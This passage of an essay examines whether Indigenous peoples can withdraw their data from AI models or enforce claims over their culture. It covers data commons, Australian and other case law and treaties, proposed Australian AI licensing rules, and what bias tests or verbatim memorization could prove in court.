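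Retraining the model without the data is the only sure remedy. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell asked Whisper's developers to work with Māori on how their data could be used, and to retrain and re-release every version of the model without the Māori recordings. The first person to reply pointed out that the post was on the page of an English-only version. Even if OpenAI had agreed to the request, people could have kept using the weights they had already downloaded.

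Researchers are also working on "unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model so that it no longer reproduces certain material. These methods take less computation than retraining, but it is difficult to prove that none of the material remains, so a community that has to rely on them must again trust the developer.

Applying withdrawal to the next model would be more practical. Developers train new models often, and a contract could require them to leave a community's data out of the next training run. This would work only if the developer kept a record of where its data came from and didn't reintroduce the material by training the new model on the old one's output. In the meantime, anyone who asks a community for training data should tell it that consent is close to permanent.

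### Data commons and their sponsors

Some Indigenous experts see data commons as a middle way between releasing data to everyone and closing it off. In a data commons, a group pools its data and sets shared rules about who may use it and for what. The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* announces a program to support such commons, run by UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research center. Its premise is that communities too often have limited influence over how others collect and use their data. Maui Hudson of Local Contexts was among the speakers at a GovLab webinar on the same subject, which The Living Library also reported.

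A commons could give small communities bargaining power that none of them has alone. It could also spread the cost of servers, lawyers and engineers, which Te Hiku has had to cover on its own. But pooling requires common rules, and one people may happily share a kind of recording that its neighbors restrict. The rules would have to let each member refuse a use that the others accept.

Microsoft's part in the program will worry some people. Running Wolf told Context that many communities refuse to work with a handful of large corporations. Yew and colleagues make a broader argument from the history of oil. In the twentieth century, Middle Eastern governments signed agreements giving American and British companies exclusive rights over oil-producing land, and therefore a good deal of control over the territory. AI companies now sell "sovereign" clouds and models to governments and communities,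 and Yew and colleagues fear that these companies will end up defining what sovereignty means.

The comparison is imperfect, as they admit, because the oil companies paid for a resource and the AI companies say they are providing one. It also can't show that this particular program is harmful. Te Hiku itself built its speech models with software from Mozilla and the chip company NVIDIA, but it trained them on its own data and kept the results. Using a company's tools is compatible with data sovereignty if the company doesn't get the data in return.

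Yew and colleagues recommend tracing where data goes and measuring how much technology the supposed beneficiaries receive. For a commons, that would mean finding out who holds the servers, whether a sponsor may train on what members contribute, and whether a community that leaves can take its recordings with it. Craig's group at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, wants to recover data that others have collected about its land and water and host it at the marae.

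## Can a people enforce claims to its culture against a model's developer?

Even if a people refuses to hand over its recordings, a developer may already have them, or have a book in which an outsider wrote down the same stories. If the developer won't remove the material, the people's remaining option is to sue. Its lawyers would probably try copyright first, because training a model involves copying text, images or sound.

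### What copyright leaves out

Copyright gives the author of a work control over copying it for a limited time, which suits novelists and composers better than communities. In a submission to IP Australia, the government agency for patents and trademarks, Dimitrios Eliades describes several ways copyright fits Indigenous heritage poorly. Copyright expires, but heritage may be thousands of years old. Copyright requires a "material form", but people pass on Dreamtime (Aboriginal creation) stories by word of mouth. Copyright also belongs at first to the author, whereas in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander cultures the owner is the community or its custodian.

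Suppose an elder told a creation story to a visiting anthropologist in 1935, who retold it in a book and died in 1950. The anthropologist owned the copyright in the book because the wording was his. Until it expired, his heirs could have licensed the story to a company without telling the elder's descendants. The copyright has now expired in Australia, so a developer there can copy the whole book without permission. If the anthropologist had taped the story instead, he or his employer would usually have owned the copyright in the recording.

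Copyright also protects only a particular expression, not the ideas, facts or style in it. A model can retell a story in new words, or produce a picture in the manner of desert dot painting, without infringing copyright, as long as the result isn't too close to a particular work. This gap matters more for language models than for photocopiers, because models mostly produce new wording.

### The waterhole painting

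An Australian case from 1998, *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles*, tested whether a people could own the copyright in a member's painting. John Bulun Bulun, a Ganalbingu artist from Arnhem Land, painted *Magpie Geese and Water Lilies at the Waterhole* in 1978 with the permission of senior members of his people. A textile company later imported about 7,600 meters of fabric that copied much of the painting, and sold more than half of the fabric. When Bulun Bulun sued, the company admitted the infringement, withdrew the fabric and agreed to a permanent ban on copying the work.

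That settled Bulun Bulun's own claim, but George Milpurrurru, the most senior Ganalbingu man, pressed a second claim on behalf of the people. The painting concerns a waterhole. According to Ganalbingu law, the clan's human ancestors emerged from it, as did their creator, a long-necked tortoise called Barnda. The painting contains meanings that only initiated people know. Bulun Bulun testified that painting it was one of his duties as an owner of the land. He probably didn't need to consult anyone before letting an art book print it, but mass production required all the traditional owners to agree. Milpurrurru argued that the people therefore had a share in the copyright.

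The Federal Court of Australia rejected that argument. Copyright exists in Australia only under the Copyright Act, which gives it to the author. People who make a work together can own it as joint authors, but supplying an artist with a subject doesn't make someone a joint author. The judge, John von Doussa, also refused to find that Bulun Bulun held the copyright in trust for his people, since he had sold the painting and kept the money without anyone objecting.

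Von Doussa did recognize a fiduciary duty, the kind a lawyer owes a client. The Ganalbingu had let Bulun Bulun use their ritual knowledge because they trusted him. In return, he could not exploit the painting in ways that broke their law, and he had to take reasonable steps against anyone who copied it unlawfully. If a copyright owner in his position failed to act, the clan could go to court itself. Bulun Bulun had acted, so the judge dismissed Milpurrurru's claim.

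This would help a people against some developers. If a company trained an image model on a photograph of the painting, the copyright holder could sue, and if the holder refused, the clan could ask a court to step in. But the clan's right lasts only as long as the copyright, which under current law will expire at the end of 2080 because Bulun Bulun died in 2010. The clan also couldn't stop a model from generating new images of geese and lilies in the same style.

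The duty arose from a relationship of trust between the artist and his people. An anthropologist who learned ritual knowledge on similar terms might owe a similar duty, but a company that scraped his book from the web has no such relationship. The ruling is also limited as a precedent. The judge didn't need his remarks about an owner who fails to act in order to decide the case, and the textile company had already dropped out, leaving a government minister's lawyers to argue the other side.

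Milpurrurru's lawyers at first suggested that rights in paintings come with native title, the Australian law that recognizes Aboriginal ownership of land. Von Doussa had no jurisdiction to decide that, but he warned that the separation of land from art might be too basic a principle for a court to change. In a later case, *Western Australia v Ward*, claimants asked the Federal Court to treat protection of cultural knowledge as part of native title. The High Court, Australia's highest, ruled in 2002 that native title covers rights connected with land or waters, not a general right to control cultural knowledge.

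### Other laws, and whom they bind

Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples comes closest to what Milpurrurru wanted. It says that Indigenous peoples have the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions, and the intellectual property in them. Traditional knowledge means know-how that a community hands down, such as the use of medicinal plants, and traditional cultural expressions include stories, songs, designs and ceremonies. But the declaration is a General Assembly resolution addressed to governments, so a people can't use it to sue a company unless a country has made it part of its own law.

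The newest treaty on traditional knowledge concerns patents. Members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, adopted it in May 2024. It requires an inventor who relies on traditional knowledge about a plant or another genetic resource to name the people who provided that knowledge when applying for a patent. The treaty binds the countries that ratify it and takes effect only after fifteen have done so. Australia has signed it and was working to implement it in February 2026, according to the Queensland Law Handbook (2026).

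The treaty could affect what companies do with a model's answers, though it does not address copying stories into training data. Suppose a drug company asks a chatbot which plants might reduce fever, and the chatbot suggests one it learned about from an ethnographer's notes. If the chatbot doesn't mention the source, the treaty allows the company to declare, honestly, that it doesn't know whose knowledge it used. A model that leaves out its sources could therefore undermine the treaty's disclosure rule.

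A WIPO committee that first met in 2001 has also been negotiating an agreement on traditional cultural expressions, which would be much more relevant to language models. The committee has draft articles but no treaty, and governments have disagreed about basic questions such as what to protect and who should benefit.

Some countries have passed laws that protect a people's collective rights in its culture. Panama's Law 20 of 2000 lets Indigenous authorities register collective rights in designs such as the mola, the layered cloth panels that Guna women sew. Mexico passed a law in 2022 that recognizes peoples' collective property in their cultural heritage and penalizes its use without consent. Both laws fix copyright's problems with authorship, and the rights registered under Panama's law, unlike copyright, don't expire. But the laws mainly apply to what people do in Panama or Mexico, and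 developers usually train their models elsewhere.

New Zealand has a detailed proposal but has not enacted most of it. In 2011 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims that the government has broken the Treaty of Waitangi, reported on Wai 262, a claim that covered Māori knowledge, arts and language. The Tribunal recommended a commission to hear complaints about offensive uses of treasured works, and about commercial uses that bypass the works' Māori guardians. The recommendations were not binding, and no government since has set up the commission.

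New Zealand passed a law in 2014 about one work, the haka "Ka Mate", which the national rugby team performs before matches. Anyone who publishes it commercially must state that Te Rauparaha composed it and was a chief of the Ngāti Toa Rangatira tribe. The only remedy is a court's declaration that someone failed to do so. A company whose chatbot printed the words for paying customers might have to include the statement too, though no court seems to have considered the question.

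United States law covers false claims about the origin of goods rather than the culture itself. The Indian Arts and Crafts Act of 1990 bars sellers from falsely suggesting that Native Americans made a product, and it lets a tribe sue a seller who does so. A shop that sold AI-generated prints as Navajo art would be an obvious target. A tribe would have a much weaker claim against the image model's developer, which sold no prints and may never have claimed that the model's pictures were Navajo.

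### Permission or payment in Australia

Governments, artists and AI companies are arguing about these questions most actively in Australia, where the rights in dispute are called Indigenous cultural and intellectual property (ICIP). As of November 2026, Australian law still did not recognize ICIP as a legal right, though existing rights such as copyright covered parts of it, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists’ Control* (2026).

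The government has promised a separate ICIP law and set aside A$13.4 million over four years to develop it. It consulted communities across the country between March and June 2024, but is still "exploring legislative options", according to the Office for the Arts' *Protecting Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property*. IP Australia has called such a law a complex, long-term project.

The law will first deal with fake art and souvenirs, and broader rights will follow in later stages, according to the Office for the Arts' *Scope of the legislation* (2024). Starting with fakes makes sense because the Productivity Commission, a government research body, found in 2022 that up to three-quarters of Indigenous-style consumer products were not the work of Indigenous people, as Chambers' *New standalone legislation for protection of Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property* reports. But a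 law against fake art and souvenirs would not stop a company from training a chatbot on recorded stories.

Sally Scales, a Pitjantjatjara artist who chairs the National Gallery of Australia's First Nations Advisory Group, says that AI images drawing on First Nations art can weaken artists' control over their work and its meaning. EconoTimes also reports that the *Guardian* searched Temu, Shein and Amazon and found Aboriginal-style products, most of them without an artist's name. The searches did not establish that AI had made any of the products.

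In June 2026, *AI Music Scraping Sparks Fears for Indigenous Cultural Rights* (Husband, 2026) reported that the use of Māori, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander music had alarmed Indigenous artists and intellectual property experts. Soon afterwards, more than 7,000 people signed an open letter organized by APRA AMCOS, which manages songwriters' rights. *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech's copyright violations* (AdNews, 2026) says the campaign followed reports that companies had allegedly trained models on Australian songs without consent.

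The Australian government had seemed to side with artists. In October 2025 it ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would have let developers copy works for training without permission. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no company should train AI on Australian work without "the artist's control". Like copyright, that phrase is framed around an individual artist, and it doesn't obviously include a people whose song has no known composer.

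By September, the government was considering proposals that would allow training on local content, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026). Lobby groups for rights holders objected. The News Media Alliance (2026) cites reports of a "safe harbor", which would protect developers from lawsuits if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) lists three other options: statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas. The government had not published a draft law, and the attorney-general said that month that she still preferred voluntary licensing.

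The options differ in how much they would let an Indigenous people refuse. Under a statutory license, the law allows the use and the developer pays a fee, so nobody can refuse. Under extended collective licensing, an organization such as APRA AMCOS negotiates for everyone in a field, including people who never joined, though they can usually opt out. A fee would go to the copyright holder, who may be an anthropologist's publisher. If the copyright has expired, the developer would have no copyright holder to pay or ask.

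ArtsHub's *An opt‑out system for AI companies to access creative works doesn’t gel* (2026) argues that such a system conflicts with the Copyright Act because it makes creators act to keep a right they already have. The burden would be heavier for a community with thousands of recordings in other people's archives, since it would first have to find them. Even listing material from a restricted ceremony in a public register could reveal too much.

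On November 24, a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train language models in Australia, with strong penalties for those that don't comply. It also called for developers to be open about their training data. In *AI is learning from creators' work*, Bansal (2026) notes that the committee's report doesn't explain how payment would work, and expects a draft law in early 2027. If "in Australia" means that the training must take place there, the rule wouldn't cover models trained abroad.

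Four days before the report, the law firm Shine announced that it was investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Bansal points out that the two approaches conflict, because a payment scheme would allow training for a price, while the plaintiffs would argue that training needed consent. Many Indigenous claims are about consent, so a generous payment scheme could leave peoples with more money and less control.

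American courts have focused on fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta, in separate cases, on training language models with books. The judge in Anthropic's case held that fair use did not cover the company's keeping of pirated copies. The judge in Meta's case ruled for the company because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he wrote that such training would often be illegal. Courts have not settled whether fair use covers generative AI more broadly.

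Neither case involved a communal work. A court considers fair use only after the plaintiff has shown that they own a copyright, so a claim over a traditional story without an owner would fail before that point. A tribe that owned the copyright in a recent recording could meet this requirement, but might then struggle to show market harm, because it can't point to lost sales if it has never sold the song and never would. This is an inference from the rulings on books, and a judge might well treat a deliberate refusal to sell differently.

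### What could a bias test prove in court?

Researchers and communities can test what information a language model has about a culture and how its outputs portray that culture. No court seems to have decided whether such test results support an Indigenous people's claim against a language model's developer. The table and analysis below are therefore inferences from older cases and general legal principles, and the details would vary by country.

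| Finding | Claim it might support | What else the people must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows restricted material | Breach of confidence | The material was still secret, someone received it in confidence, and the developer knew or should have known |
| The model reproduces a text, song or picture | Unauthorized copying | The copyright is in force, the people own it or can make the owner act, and no exception applies |
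| The model credits the wrong source or distorts the culture | False attribution or misleading sales, but often none | A named author received the wrong credit, or a false label misled buyers |
| The model knows nothing about the culture | Usually none, occasionally discrimination | A particular service treated members of the people worse, without a good reason |

**Restricted material.** A claim for breach of confidence doesn't require an author or a fixed work, so it avoids two of copyright's problems. In *Foster v Mountford* (1976), which von Doussa cited, Pitjantjatjara men stopped the sale of an anthropologist's book in Australia's Northern Territory because it revealed religious secrets that elders had told him decades earlier. Unlike the anthropologist, a developer usually gets its data indirectly, and courts generally hold an indirect recipient responsible only once it knows, or ought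 to know, that the information is confidential.

A community could send the developer a written notice, which would make it harder to claim ignorance later, but the notice would have to identify the material without revealing the secret. Publication is a greater obstacle. Von Doussa held that the waterhole painting's imagery could not be called secret, because the painting had been sold and had appeared in an art book, apparently with permission. If a model learned about a ceremony from a book that has been in libraries for fifty years, a court may decide that the ceremony is no longer secret.

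**Reproduction.** A correct answer is weak evidence of where a model learned something, while a long word-for-word passage can be very strong evidence. The difference can be put in terms of odds. Let $H$ be the claim that the training data included a copy of a certain archive, and $E$ the model's output. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

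Suppose the odds of copying start even, and the model then correctly answers a question about a ceremony. It would do so 60% of the time if it had trained on the archive and 40% of the time if it had not, because other books also describe the ceremony. The last fraction is therefore 60/40, or 1.5, and the probability of copying rises only from 50% to 60%.

Suppose instead that the model repeats fifty words exactly, including a spelling mistake found only in the archive's transcript. If that would happen 5% of the time with the archive in the training data and 0.01% of the time without it, the fraction is 500 and the probability rises to 99.8%. But if the model doesn't repeat the passage, the probability falls only to about 49%. Models can't reproduce most of their training text, so a developer can't prove that it didn't copy an archive by showing that its model doesn't reproduce it.

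The cultural tests described in earlier sections mostly involve asking questions or counting themes, so they resemble the first example. A community that suspects copying would do better to look for long exact matches and distinctive errors. It could also plant an odd sentence in its catalog notes as a trap, though presumably not in the stories. In November 2025, a Munich court gave weight to such evidence when it ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics that its models had memorized. Those songs had known authors, and a collecting society sued on their behalf.

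A developer's own records can be better evidence than any test. The public knows that OpenAI trained Whisper on Māori recordings because the company reported it. But an audit of more than 1,800 training datasets, described in *The Data We Don't See* (Noh, 2026), found that over half of the licenses were wrongly categorized and more than 70% of the datasets lacked essential attribution information. The Australian committee's proposal on transparency could therefore help Indigenous claimants more than its proposal on payment. Even without a transparency law, a suspicious output might persuade a judge to order a developer to disclose what data it trained on.

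The distortions Indigenous people complain about most are often the hardest to sue over. When Copilot added invented words to a Welcome to Country, it misrepresented a language, but no author received false credit and nobody bought anything under a false label. Australian law gives individual authors rights against false attribution and derogatory treatment of their work. The government drafted a version for communities in 2003, but Parliament never passed it.

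Consumer law has worked better in cases about sales. In 2019, an Australian court fined the souvenir company Birubi Art A$2.3 million for implying that Aboriginal people had made boomerangs and other goods that came from Indonesia. The same reasoning could apply to someone who sells AI-generated pictures as Aboriginal art. To hold the developer liable, claimants would probably need to show that it had itself made a misleading claim, for example by advertising "authentic" Aboriginal designs.

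If a model can't provide any information about a people, that isn't evidence that its developer took anything from them. If anything, it slightly favors the developer, who may have respected a request to leave the material out. A low score on a cultural quiz therefore can't by itself show wrongdoing.

Discrimination law is the exception, because it is often concerned with results rather than where data came from. Suppose a public health line uses speech recognition that gets 30% of words wrong for Māori callers speaking English and 10% for everyone else. If callers get worse care as a result, a bias measurement would be central to the case. But the claim would belong to the callers harmed by the errors, and it would usually be against the agency that runs the line. Winning wouldn't give a tribe any control over its songs. Researchers would also need results for that service and that group,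 because the national averages that most bias tests report would be of little use.

### Should peoples have stronger rights?

One objection to cultural property is that it would stop a living culture from changing. If a tribe owned its designs forever, its young artists might need permission to change them, and outsiders could no longer borrow from them as artists have always borrowed from each other.

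The Ganalbingu rules in *Bulun Bulun* suggest that control and change can go together. The artist could sell his work for his own benefit, could probably approve an art book on his own, and needed wider agreement only for something like mass production. The objection has more force against a public register that describes exactly what a traditional design looks like, because officials might treat the description as the standard. A register could avoid this by recording whom to ask about a kind of design and letting those people decide which designs belong to it.

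It can also be unclear who speaks for a people. The Ganalbingu had a good answer. Milpurrurru was their most senior member, and a *djungayi*, a kind of manager related to the owners through their mothers, had to make sure everyone followed the law. Even so, the group the lawyers described included relatives from other clans and anyone else the claimants recognized as an owner. The question is much harder for a whole language, whose speakers may belong to dozens of tribes or to none.

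Uncertainty about who can consent to the use of a people's culture doesn't justify assuming consent. If nobody can show authority over a sacred song, a developer can leave it out with little loss. But leaving out an entire language because its speakers disagree would greatly harm those who want to use a chatbot in it. A sensible law would therefore let a small group veto the use of its own restricted material, but not the use of a language that many others share.

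I find the free speech objection hardest to answer. Copyright already limits what people can say, but it expires, leaves ideas free, and usually has exceptions for criticism and news. A permanent right over a culture could lack all of those limits. If a people's leaders could block "derogatory" portrayals, they could use that power against journalists, historians or dissenting members of their own people. A law creating such a right would probably be unconstitutional in the United States.

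The risk of censorship depends on what the right covers. A rule that developers must get permission before training on a tribe's recordings would restrict copying by companies, but anyone could still describe or criticize the songs or write about the people who sing them. A right to correct how a chatbot portrays a people would come much closer to censorship. Many of the harms that bias researchers measure involve this kind of portrayal, where existing law offers the least help and a new legal right would carry the greatest risk of censorship.
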